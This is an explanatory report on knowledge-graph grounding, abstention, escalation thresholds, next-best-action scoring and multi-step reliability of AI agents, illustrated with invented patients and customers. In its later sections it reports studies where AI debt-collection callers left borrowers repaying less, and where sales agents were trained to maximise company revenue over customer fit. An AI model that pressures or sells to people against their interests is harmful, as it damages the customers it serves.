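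Sun and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without the reward. They tested it on WikiWebQuestions, a set of questions that real people asked, and GTSQA, a synthetic set with its own gold triples. All figures are percentages.

| Training | WikiWebQuestions: correct | WikiWebQuestions: coverage | GTSQA: correct | GTSQA: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 70.1 | 70.6 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
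| Plus reinforcement learning, no evidence reward | 74.4 | 72.9 | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| Plus a language model's score for the reasoning | 75.4 | 74.1 | 48.3 | 53.4 |
| Plus the evidence reward instead | 76.9 | 78.3 | 50.5 | 58.6 |

The evidence reward raised coverage by 5.4 and 7.2 points, while repeated training runs differed by only about half a point. Accuracy also rose, but by less. Using a language model to judge the reasoning helped much less, perhaps because reasoning can read well even when the agent hasn't looked anything up.

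The coverage column shows the average share of each question's gold triples that the agent's queries returned, including questions the agent got wrong. So 78.3% is not the share of supported answers. If every question needed two triples, the agent could have found both for 78.3% of questions and neither for the rest, or both for only 56.6% and one for all the others. A hospital would want to know which, because a nurse who has to check a warning can't do much with half the evidence for it.

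The gold triples for WikiWebQuestions are a little uncertain because a language model selected which paths counted as evidence. Its selections matched those of human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200. Even the best agent missed, on average, about two-fifths of the evidence on GTSQA, which contains only public facts.

The Knowledge-Grounded Rate is a cruder measure that needs no gold triples. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) define it in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* as the average weight across answers. An answer gets a weight of 1 if it comes entirely from running queries on the graph, 0.5 if the model picks from retrieved candidates using its own knowledge, and 0 if the model answers from memory. An agent that retrieves Ms A's medicines, then decides from memory which one interacts with ibuprofen, would get 0.5.

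Without a graph, GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 score of 47.7 on WebQSP but a grounding rate of zero. F1 measures how well a model's list of answers matches the reference list. Plan-on-Graph, an agent that plans its search and corrects itself, had a grounding rate of 63.3% on WebQSP and 37.1% on the harder CWQ questions. The new system, which also checks conditions such as "American directors" in the graph, had rates of 90.4% and 69.1%.

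This rate measures where an answer came from, so an answer from a badly written query still gets full weight. The paper's combined score, Faithful-F1, has a further problem because it multiplies two averages. If an agent is right on half of the questions and grounded on half, its score is 0.25 whether the grounded answers are the right ones or the wrong ones.

### When the record is empty

The definition of support has a gap that matters for safety. It works only for questions where adding triples can add answers but never remove any. It doesn't cover an answer like "Ms A has no allergies", because no collection of facts about her medicines and hospital stays can establish that.

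Suppose her record contains no allergy. Either she has none, or nobody wrote it down. A missing triple means that the fact is unknown under the open-world assumption, and false under the closed-world assumption. The same organisation may need both. Mr B's supplier issues his bills, so if its ledger shows no debt, he probably owes nothing. But the supplier learns about his oxygen concentrator only if someone tells it, so a missing record of one is very weak evidence that he doesn't have one.

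Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, sort claims into four groups according to the evidence the system has. For the claim "Ms A is allergic to penicillin", they would look like this:

| Status | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Supported | an entry for a severe reaction to penicillin |
| Contradicted | a specialist's test that ruled out the allergy |
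| Unsupported | nothing about penicillin |
| Out of schema | no way to record an allergy |

Many systems treat the last two rows as a "no". This is a hard rule, one that either keeps or rejects each claim. Li and Song prove that no hard rule using only the observed graph can both reject every false unsupported claim and keep every true claim that nobody recorded.

The proof needs only two possible worlds. In the first, Ms A had a severe reaction to penicillin as a child and nobody recorded it. In the second, she has never reacted to it. Her record is the same in both and doesn't mention penicillin. The rule gets the same question, claim and record in both worlds, so it has to make the same decision. If it keeps the claim that she is allergic, it keeps a false claim in the second world, and if it rejects the claim, it loses a true one in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because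 the odds of keeping the claim are the same in both worlds, so the rule can't be certain to keep it in the first and reject it in the second.

A better model or a longer search can't fix this, because the missing information isn't in the record. But the theorem doesn't show how often such cases occur, and it doesn't make hard rules wrong where the record is complete. The agent can also still get new information. For example, if a nurse asks Ms A about penicillin, the two worlds no longer have the same record.

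The theorem rules out avoiding both kinds of mistake, but an organisation can still choose which one to make. For example, a clinic can stop an agent from suggesting penicillin until someone has recorded an answer about allergies. This rule will delay treatment for some patients with no allergy, but it prevents the agent from treating a missing answer as permission to suggest the drug.

Li and Song prefer a soft penalty while the agent is still reasoning:

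p(c) ∝ p₀(c) × e^(−λE(c))

Here p₀(c) is the probability that the language model assigns to a candidate line of reasoning c, E(c) measures how badly c fits the graph, and λ sets how much the graph counts. With λ = 1, a supported candidate with E = 0 keeps its full weight, an unsupported one with E = 2 keeps about 14%, and a contradicted one with E = 6 keeps about 0.2%. A hard rule is an infinite penalty, which cuts the weight to zero.

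The soft penalty lets the agent keep considering an unrecorded allergy until it can ask about it. It doesn't make the allergy more likely to be real. Someone also has to choose the penalties, and a larger λ makes the agent more sensitive to mistakes in the graph. Li and Song present a theory without experiments, so they offer no evidence that soft penalties make agents more accurate.

### What missing facts cost

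El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, measured how accuracy changes when a graph lacks triples that agents need. For each question, they randomly removed a share of the triples on the path from the question's entity to the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after they removed 40% of these triples. Explore-over-Graph (XoG) is their own method.

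| Model and method | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% removed | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Think-on-Graph | 86.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.5, XoG | 87.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Think-on-Graph | 85.8 | 78.6 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, XoG | 89.2 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

The heavy deletions lowered scores by only four to nine points, but they removed the whole benefit of the graph. GPT-5.5 with no graph scored 79.1% on WebQSP and 74.0% on CWQ, almost exactly what it scored with Think-on-Graph and the damaged graph. The losses were small because the model could still answer many questions from its memory of famous people and places. An agent has no such memory of Ms A's medicines, so these scores are probably a poor guide to what the same gaps would do in a hospital.

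Scores can fall much further for systems that write a query. ChatKBQA fell from 78.1% to 49.5% on WebQSP and from 76.5% to 39.3% on CWQ. An exact query returns nothing if one link it needs is missing, whereas an agent that explores may find another route or answer from memory. On a third set of questions, which uses Wikidata, the F1 of the best untrained method fell from 0.81 to 0.40, although every question could still be answered by another route after the deletions. That test used GPT-3.5-Turbo, so current models might well do better.

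Gaps also add up along a path. If an answer needs three triples and the agent has a 90% chance of finding each, it finds all three only 73% of the time. That figure assumes the gaps are independent, and Li and Song point out that they often aren't. If the agent fails to find Ms A's latest hospital stay, it also loses everything attached to that stay.

XoG guesses links that are missing from the graph. It first looks up which relations are typical for an entity of that type, such as "spouse" or "educated at" for a person. A separate model, trained on the rest of the graph, then ranks the entities that could be at the other end, and the language model picks among them. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and 40% of the needed triples missing, XoG answered 77.6% of WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 62.0% without the guessed entities.

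This is useful for finding out who someone's spouse is, but I wouldn't be the right kind of evidence for a prescription.

Many people with heart failure take a water tablet, so this method would probably add one to Ms A's list if the list had none. That guess could be wrong for her even if it is right for most such patients. A guessed triple should therefore be labelled as a guess, and the agent should use it as a reason to check and never as part of her record.

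El Khatib and Difallah also warn that random deletion may not resemble real gaps. In a hospital's graph, gaps are likely to cluster, for example around medicines that patients buy without a prescription.

### Facts that are stale, mismatched or wrong

A wrong triple can be harder to notice than a missing one, because the agent still gets a result and has no reason to keep looking. An empty result might make someone suspicious.

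Some triples are wrong because the software that extracted them from text left out a condition. *A2RAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that allows a bank to make certain trades in a region, provided that daily volatility stays below 2%. The extracted triple records only that the region permits the bank to trade. In Ms A's case, a discharge letter might tell her to restart warfarin on 9 October if a blood test is satisfactory. The triple "Ms A takes warfarin" would omit both the date and the test, so it would be wrong today and still wrong on 9 October if the test was unsatisfactory.

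A triple that was right when it was recorded can still fail to support an answer if it has no date. Sun and colleagues, checking evidence for WikiWebQuestions, give the example of a question about who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1999. A path that connects a person to the office doesn't answer it, because the person may have held the office in another year. Similarly, an undated "Ms A takes warfarin" doesn't establish that she takes it now.

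Mapping errors arise when two sources use different names for one thing, or the same name for two different things. The A2RAG paper describes a trading firm that appeared in logs as "CFH", "CFH Clearing" and "[GUI] CFH". Unless software joins these names, the graph has three unconnected firms, each with some of the facts. If Ms A's record contains "warfarin sodium" and the drug graph contains "warfarin", a missing link between them would hide the interaction with ibuprofen.

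Merging too many nodes is also risky. In *Beyond Explicit Edges*, Gao and Metaxas (2026) found separate nodes for "butterfly", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies" in graphs that software had built from one article. Merging them all would imply that every butterfly lays eggs. Their system instead adds temporary links between similar nodes during a search, which avoids permanent damage to the graph, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. But similarity is a weak test for medicines. The software may well rate warfarin and apixaban as similar because both are blood thinners, yet they have different interactions and doses.

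Sources can also contradict each other, as when Ms A's medicine list and her discharge letter differ on warfarin. If the graph keeps only one of the two, the agent can't detect the conflict, and if it keeps both without dates, the agent can't resolve it.

These errors are harder to measure than missing facts. MedCP's graph turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but the results don't distinguish mistakes caused by wrong triples from those caused by poor searches of correct triples.

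### Dates, sources and checks

The simplest protection is to store more than the bare fact. Like Ms A's weight reading, her prescription can have its own node:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Ms A | has prescription | Prescription 1 |
| Prescription 1 | is for | warfarin |
| Prescription 1 | started on | 3 March 2024 |
| Prescription 1 | stopped on | 5 October 2026 |
| Prescription 1 | has source for stop date | discharge letter |

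The agent can now determine that she no longer has a current prescription, and that she stopped taking the drug recently enough for it still to be acting. A nurse can open the letter and check. But the dates help only if somebody enters the stop date and the agent retrieves them.

A2RAG uses the graph to find the relevant passages, then answers from their original wording, so it can recover a condition that the triple left out. Liu and colleagues report that, on two public sets of questions that need several documents, A2RAG found 9.9 and 11.8 percentage points more of the relevant material in its first two results. They also report that it used about half the tokens and took about half as long as a system that searches step by step. These gains are for the whole system, so they don't show how much came from recovering lost conditions.

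Another response is to have an agent check the triples. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SHARP. It plans how to test each triple, drawing on 200 worked examples of earlier checks. It can look up definitions, neighbouring facts and short paths in the graph, and search Wikipedia and the web. It then judges the triple true or false and gives the evidence it found.

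SHARP correctly classified 87.1% of triples from one public graph and 93.6% from another. In each test, the researchers had made half of the triples false by replacing one entity with another of the same type. A real graph should have far fewer errors, so a verdict of "false" would be less likely to be correct.

On the second graph, SHARP accepted 89.1% of the true triples. Given its overall accuracy, it must have rejected about 98% of the false ones. If 50 triples in 1,000 were false, SHARP would reject 49 of them, but also about 104 true ones. A hospital that deleted every rejected triple would therefore delete about twice as many true triples as false ones.

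A checker's verdict can also be correct without being supported by its evidence. Ma and colleagues examined 100 triples that SHARP had judged correctly and found that its evidence supported the verdict in 84. They recommend that the checker abstain and a person review the case when evidence is conflicting or insufficient, and that the graph not update automatically. But SHARP has to give a verdict when it reaches its step limit, so anyone who follows this advice would need to change that.

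SHARP is also better suited to general knowledge than to personal records. Wikipedia may help check whether warfarin interacts with ibuprofen, but not whether Ms A took a tablet this morning. To check that, someone has to ask her or look at another record, such as the pharmacy's.

### A guarantee for paths

Even with good data, an agent may find several possible paths through the graph and have no reliable way to choose among them. Conformal calibration, a general statistical method, uses the model's confidence to select a set of paths that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

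Suppose a clinic has 99 past questions for which experts have marked the correct path. The agent gives each of these paths a score, with lower scores for paths it is more confident in. To get a 90% guarantee, the clinic sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off. In general, with n questions and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

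and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the agent keeps every path that scores at or below the cut-off. If the new question is like the old ones, its correct path is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it falls at or below the cut-off, which gives the 90%.

The guarantee depends mainly on the new questions being like the old ones. Formally, the old and new questions must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities. This condition fails if the hospital changes its medicine codes after calibration, or calibrates on routine check-ups and then uses the agent for people like Ms A.

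The 90% is also an average over all patients. If a tenth of them, like Ms A, have just left hospital, the set could contain the correct path for only 63% of that group and 93% of everyone else, and the guarantee would still hold.

Calibration can't repair the graph either. If the correct path is missing for 15 of the 99 questions, only 84 have a score, and no cut-off can deliver 90%. That failure is at least visible. A stale fact is worse because experts who mark paths using the same stale graph will mark the wrong path as correct, and the guarantee will then apply to finding that wrong path.

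### When the agent should abstain

If the evidence is too weak, the agent can abstain and pass the case on. A2RAG, by Liu and colleagues, checks whether the passages are relevant, whether they support the answer and whether the answer resolves the question. If a check fails, the system rewrites the question to address the failure and tries again, typically two or three times at most, before abstaining. The limit keeps it from searching until something looks like support. But a language model may make these checks, so an answer can pass all three and still be wrong.

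An agent can also abstain whenever its support score falls below a threshold. Li and Song show that with a threshold of 0.95, at most 5% of the answers it gives will be wrong, provided that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 95% of answers with a score of 0.95 are correct, and likewise for other scores. A good fit with the graph doesn't guarantee calibration, so the clinic has to compare scores with outcomes, and do so again when its patients or data change.

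An agent that abstained at every blank entry would pass almost every case to staff, because few of the supplier's customers will have an explicit entry saying that they use no medical equipment. The supplier can avoid this by making the agent abstain only where the missing fact could change the decision. For example, the agent can send Mr B a copy of his bill despite his blank entry, but before a disconnection it should stop until someone has asked him whether he uses medical equipment.

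## How does the agent choose the next action?

Suppose the agent has found Ms A's warfarin prescription, the drug's interaction with ibuprofen and a single weight reading, and estimates a 4% chance that she needs urgent care today. Whether 4% justifies a same-day call depends on how much harm would result from missing an urgent need and how much from calling unnecessarily.

### A threshold for escalation

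Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_miss the cost of leaving an emergency in the routine queue, and C_false the cost of a needless call. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. If the agent escalates, it is wrong only when there is no emergency, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it doesn't escalate, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Escalating is better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

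which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless call, the threshold for calling is 1/51, or about 2%. Ms A is above it. If a needless call counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.96 from calling her and 2 from leaving her in the queue.

A clinic that follows this rule accepts many needless calls, because it will find nothing wrong in 50 of every 51 calls to patients right at the threshold. The result also depends heavily on the ratio. If a miss were only 10 times as bad as a needless call, the threshold would be 9% and Ms A would stay in the routine queue. No graph contains the right ratio, so the clinic has to choose it.

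The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. If the agent estimates a 1% chance of an emergency for each patient in a group where 4% have one, it will leave them all in the queue even if it applies the formula correctly.

The agent can often ask a question before deciding. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ms A's weight from last week would reveal a sudden gain, raising the probability of an emergency to 16%, and an 80% chance that it would lower the probability to 1%. The agent would then escalate only in the first case, and the expected loss would fall from 0.96 to 0.57, counting a needless call as 1. The question is worth asking if the delay does less harm than about 0.4 of a needless call. If no answer could move the probability across the threshold for escalating, the question wouldn't help with this decision.

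### When there are more patients than calls

The threshold is set as if the clinic had time for every call worth making. In the invented clinic from earlier, the nurses had time to call fewer than half of the flagged patients. They called patients in no particular order and reached about 18 urgent ones. With a perfect ranking, they would have reached all 40 urgent patients that the agent flagged.

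When the nurse's time is fixed, a call to Ms A takes minutes that the nurse could have spent helping someone else. The agent should therefore rank patients by the expected benefit per minute of calling them. The third column in this example gives the harm, measured in needless calls, that a call would prevent if the case were an emergency.

| Patient | Chance of emergency | Harm prevented | Expected benefit | Minutes | Benefit per minute |
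|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A | 4% | 50 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Mr C | 10% | 15 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Mrs D | 6% | 50 | 3.0 | 30 | 0.10 |

Ranking by probability puts Mr C first, ranking by expected benefit puts Mrs D first, and ranking by benefit per minute puts Ms A first. An agent that sorts only by probability can therefore spend the nurses' time badly even if all its probabilities are right.

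The cut-off now depends on the queue. On a busy Monday, the nurses might run out of time before they reach anyone below 6%, although the formula sets the threshold at 2%. The clinic should count the patients who fall between the two thresholds, because by its own valuation they are worth calling, but it lacks the staff to call them. It also needs a limit on waiting time, or new arrivals could keep a low-ranked patient waiting indefinitely.

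### How commercial systems score actions

Mr B's supplier has to choose among several actions. Commercial systems usually make this choice by applying rules and then a score. Pega's *Action arbitration*, a training page from a large seller of such software, describes three kinds of rule. Eligibility rules remove actions that a customer can't have, such as a credit card for someone under 18. Applicability rules depend on the customer's current situation. For example, if a customer is about to leave, a bank might show them an offer to stay instead of a credit card. Suitability rules remove actions that would be inappropriate, such as a 30-year mortgage for someone already deep in debt.

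The software then scores each remaining action and picks the highest:

priority = P × C × V × L

P is the propensity, the predicted chance that the customer responds as the company hopes. C is a weight for the context, such as a customer calling to close an account. V is the action's financial value to the company, and L is a "lever" that managers use to raise or lower an action's priority.

On the training page, a context weight is a percentage from 0 to 100. In Pega's *Arbitration strategy*, an older manual page, a weighting of 55 becomes a multiplier of 1.55. A company that confused the two scales would shrink a score it meant to raise.

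Suppose the supplier is choosing between a reminder and a payment plan for Mr B, with C and L both set to 1. The reminder is meant to get this month's bill paid, and the plan is meant to clear his whole debt within a year.

| Action | Chance of success (P) | Value to supplier (V) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0.50 | 20 | 10 |
| Payment plan | 0.15 | 60 | 9 |

The agent chooses the reminder by a narrow margin. If a manager set the reminder's lever to 80%, its score would fall to 8 and Mr B would get the plan instead, although nothing about him had changed. The rules protect customers better than the score does, but they work only on recorded facts. A rule against sending disconnection warnings to people with medical equipment can't protect Mr B if the supplier has no record of his oxygen concentrator.

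Some systems leave out value. AWS's *Next-Best-Action recipe*, the documentation for an Amazon cloud tool, defines the next best action as the one the user is most likely to take. The reminder would also rank first under that definition, with a likelihood of 0.50 against 0.15. Boston Consulting Group's *The Science Behind Next Best Action Programs* describes scoring customers on their likelihood of responding as the dominant approach.

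### What the action changes

Propensity counts outcomes in an action's favour even if they would have happened anyway. Suppose Mr B has a 0.48 chance of paying this month's bill without a reminder and a 0.05 chance of clearing his debt without a plan.

| Action | Chance with it | Chance without it | Difference | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 |
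| Payment plan | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 60 | 6 |

The order reverses, and the plan is now 15 times as valuable as the reminder. The reminder had a high score because Mr B usually pays the monthly bill anyway. A full calculation would count both outcomes under both actions, because a plan might also affect whether he pays this month.

The difference that an action makes is its uplift. For an action a and a customer with recorded features x,

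uplift(a, x) = E[Y | a, x] − E[Y | no action, x]

where E means the expected value and Y is the outcome. Uplift can be negative, for example if a stern letter makes a customer stop opening his post.

Nobody can observe Mr B both with and without the plan, so the supplier has to compare different people. This mainly assumes that, among customers with the same recorded features, those who got the plan would have fared the same without it as those who didn't get it. Random assignment makes this true on average, but the assumption often fails in ordinary records because an adviser may have offered plans mainly to people who sounded willing to pay.

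Suppose the supplier randomly offers plans to 500 of 1,000 customers like Mr B. If 75 of them clear their debt and 25 of the other 500 do, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, give or take about 4. Testing the reminder would take far more customers, with nearly 10,000 in each group to reliably detect a rise from 48% to 50%. Estimating the uplift for narrower kinds of customer would take even more.

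### Learning while acting, and learning from logs

A contextual bandit is a method that learns while it acts. It uses a customer's features to choose an action and observes the result of that action only, so it must sometimes try uncertain actions to learn whether they are better. Thompson sampling is a common way to do this. The software keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws a random value from each range and takes the action with the highest draw. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the software chooses poor actions less often.

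Bandits can have the same problem as propensity scores. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a bandit that keeps recommending a treatment because the patients who receive it tend to do well. An uplift bandit instead recommends the treatment only to patients who do better because of it.

*Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) compared this kind of system with ordinary rule-based campaigns in a trial with 6.4 million users of a tax-filing app. The agents used Thompson sampling on estimated uplift to choose the timing, channel and message for each user. Their messages led to 21% fewer unsubscribes, and users in that group filed earlier. But the two groups converged by the deadline, so the agents mostly changed when people filed. Jeunen and Wheeler both work for Aampe, which builds the system. Their explanation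 is a little inconsistent, because they say that message volume didn't fall but later credit the agents with "fewer total interventions".

In the standard bandit model, today's action affects only today's result. This is doubtful for debt, where a harsh letter may bring in one payment but lose the customer's trust. *When Less Is More?*, a study of debt collection for small loans, optimised actions either for each instalment, which cut harsh actions by 49%, or for the whole loan, which cut them by 60%. The instalment version avoided harsh actions throughout, while the whole-loan version did little at first and became harsher later. The best action for Mr B can therefore depend on the period the system optimises for.

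Experiments can also harm people, and no supplier should try out disconnection on Mr B to see what happens. Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how a new way of choosing actions would have performed. Its basic formula is

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged cases, and rᵢ is the result of action aᵢ for customer i. μ is the probability that the old system would take that action, and π is the probability that the new one would. An action gets a large weight if the old system took it rarely and the new one would take it often.

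Suppose the old system randomly chose 100 of 1,000 customers like Mr B, offered them a plan and did nothing for the rest. Fifteen of the 100 cleared their debt, as did 45 of the other 900. To evaluate offering everyone a plan, each of the 15 successes gets a weight of 10, so the estimate is 15 × 10 × 60 / 1,000, or 9 per customer. The estimate for doing nothing for anyone is 3. The difference is 6, as before, but the estimate for the plan is based on only 15 successes, so the plan's true value could plausibly be from about 5 to 13.

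This works only if the old system had some chance of taking each action the new one would take. The supplier must also know those probabilities or be able to estimate them from everything that influenced the choice. If the old system never offered plans to customers with medical equipment, its logs can't show what a plan would do for Mr B.

### What a language model adds

A language-model agent makes this last problem worse because it can suggest actions that no earlier system took, such as a plan that starts after Mr B's next pension payment. That flexibility is also one of the main reasons to use it. The language model can gather the relevant facts, propose options, score them, and write or speak the message. The evidence differs a lot between these jobs.

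A trial at a Dutch debt-collection agency offers suggestive evidence that language models could help with gathering facts. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers between two groups in 2020. Collection officers decided whom to call in one group and an algorithm decided in the other, but the same human team made all the calls. The algorithm achieved higher repayment with fewer calls, partly by finding useful signals in the collectors' free-text notes. The trial's registry entry doesn't give the size of the effect or describe the algorithm as a language model. But language models read notes well, so they could plausibly provide the same benefit.

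The results are much weaker for proposing actions. *CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write clinical orders, including the drug, dose, frequency and priority. The model assesses the patient, makes a diagnosis, and proposes and ranks orders, and it can search medical texts or calculate risk scores as it works. Another language model compared its orders with those in the patients' records.

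On ClinicalBench, a set of cases that the agent hadn't trained on, about 33% of its orders matched the record, and it found about 40% of the recorded orders. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 31.9, barely above the best rival's 31.0. It named the right drug 56% of the time but the right dose only 17% of the time, and one rival did better on doses, at 22%. If such an agent correctly proposed warfarin for Ms A but got the dose wrong, she could bleed or have a clot.

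These figures may somewhat understate the agent's ability, because two good doctors can write different orders for the same patient. A match also doesn't prove that the order helped the patient. One clinician rated 100 cases and preferred CAREAgent to two rivals on accuracy and safety, but the comparison didn't include a doctor's own orders. Because the model has only 7 billion parameters, much larger current models may do better. Hou and colleagues say that CAREAgent falls short of experienced clinicians and recommend it only as decision support.

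In *LCM-Promo*, the cleanest test of scoring, Midavaine, Fok and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict how lapsed customers of iFood, a Brazilian food-delivery company, would respond to discounts. The prompt describes the customer, the session and the possible discounts. The model gives each discount a probability of being the smallest one that would get the customer to order. If it gives 0.10 to no discount, 0.05 to a 10% discount and 0.03 to a 20% discount, the chance of an order with 20% off is the sum of the three, 0.18, an uplift of 0.08 over offering no discount.

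For a month, iFood randomly assigned 10% of lapsed customers to the new model and 90% to its old forecasting method. Both groups had the same budget constraint and the same software for allocating discounts. The new model raised the number of orders by 1% and cut the cost of promotions by 6%. These are relative changes, so a 1% rise would take a conversion rate from 10% to 10.1%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its authors work for the companies involved.

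The trial is decent evidence that the new system saved money, but weaker evidence that the language model was the reason. The old method used about 50 customer segments and the new one more than 1,000, so finer segmentation may explain much of the gain. In an earlier test on randomised data, the language model did no better than an uplift random forest, a conventional statistical method. Its training data also label the discount at which someone ordered as the smallest that would have worked, though that person may have been about to order anyway, like Mr B with his monthly bill.

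LCM-Promo is also very different from an agent that reasons about a customer and writes "0.15" in its answer. That number would be a guess unless someone had checked it against what happened to similar customers. For Mr B, a sensible arrangement would have the agent collect the facts and suggest options, and a separately tested model estimate the uplift of each option.

Deciding which call to make is a different skill from making it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI callers were substantially less effective than humans at getting borrowers to repay. Switching to humans after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later payments. Those calls took place in early 2024 or before, so current systems may be better.

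A newer study, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), reports much better results for sales. Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to see a sales agent called Javo, another agent or no agent. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5% to 15%). Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo. The paper defines revenue as net of refunds made up to 30 October 2026. That date hasn't passed, so the published figure can't include all the refunds, which is a serious problem for a study of whether an agent sells people things they want.

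### Whose value does the agent maximise?

Nearly all of these business studies measure success by the company's sales, repayments or lower costs. In Pega's own example, a customer qualifies for both a 15-year and a 25-year mortgage, and the formula ranks the 25-year one higher because it is more profitable for the bank. The training page doesn't discuss which is better for the customer. Javo's training similarly favours replies that came before a purchase or booking over replies after which the customer stalled or left, so a customer who leaves because the product doesn't suit him counts as a failure.

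Uplift doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a disconnection warning would raise Mr B's chance of clearing his debt from 0.05 to 0.55. With a value of 60, the gain is 30, five times that of the payment plan. Even if the estimate is accurate, the warning could still be wrong, because Mr B might go without food to pay, or spend weeks afraid of losing his oxygen. V doesn't include these harms. The supplier can subtract a penalty for harm to the customer, or forbid the warning whatever its score. Forbidding it seems safer here, because an error in estimating the penalty could still rank the warning first.

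A badly chosen objective can do unintended harm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that selected American patients for extra care. The care was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted their future medical costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, and it didn't use race as an input. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

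The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation removed the whole gap, and a practical fix would probably achieve less. They also trained new models on the same data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions.

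The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. That was a test on existing data, and improvements were planned for a later version, so the result doesn't show how much patients' care changed.

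Even a perfect measure of illness would not always identify the patients who benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes rest on the assumption that the sickest patients will gain the most. That is often reasonable, but some very sick patients may gain little from another phone call, while someone like Ms A could avoid a bleed if a nurse told her in time not to take the ibuprofen. To find out who gains most, a clinic would have to compare similar patients with and without the call, just as the supplier has to do for payment plans.

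## How often do agents complete multi-step tasks correctly?

Suppose the supplier's agent decides to offer Mr B a payment plan. It still has to confirm who is calling, find his account, read the balance, check the register of medical needs, look up the rules for payment plans, work out what he can afford, get his agreement, create the plan, cancel the reminder that would otherwise go out, and add a note to his account. If it gets each of these ten steps right 95% of the time, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of success is

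0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With 27 such steps it would be 25%. An agent that answers 95% of single questions correctly could therefore fail most long tasks.

Real tasks rarely follow this formula, because mistakes often share a cause. If the agent opens another customer's account, it will also get the balance, the medical register and the plan wrong. Mistakes then cluster in a few tasks, so more tasks come out right than the formula predicts. Some mistakes, such as a clumsy note, do little harm. The agent can also notice and correct mistakes. If it corrects half of them, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and all ten succeed 78% of the time. But it needs a sign that something has gone wrong, and a tool call about the wrong customer doesn't produce an error.

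Evaluators can't work out an agent's success rate on multi-step tasks from its accuracy on single steps. They have to test it on whole tasks, preferably several times each.

### One run and every run

The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent completes in one run. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of the same task. If p is the agent's chance of success on a given task, then

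pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks

Two agents can have the same average success rate but fail in different ways. For example, agent A might have an 80% chance of completing each of ten tasks, while agent B always completes eight of them and never completes the other two.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 80% |
| All of 4 runs | 41% | 80% |
| All of 8 runs | 17% | 80% |

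Because p is unknown, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate pass^k as the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%.

With either agent, the supplier would get about 2,000 failures in 10,000 such requests. Pass^k helps show whether those failures are unpredictable or happen on the same kinds of request each time. Agent A can treat two customers in the same position differently, so one successful test of a case is weak evidence that it will handle the next similar customer correctly. Agent B fails on the same kinds of request every time, so the supplier can find them by testing and give them to staff. Without that testing, the agent will repeatedly fail the same customers.

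Repeated tasks also raise the chance of an error for a single person. Ms A sends in her weight every morning. If an agent handles each reading correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 74% chance of getting through 30 days without a mistake.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where someone can try several versions of a program and keep one that works. A clinic can't do that with actions such as warfarin orders, so pass@k doesn't suit clinical use.

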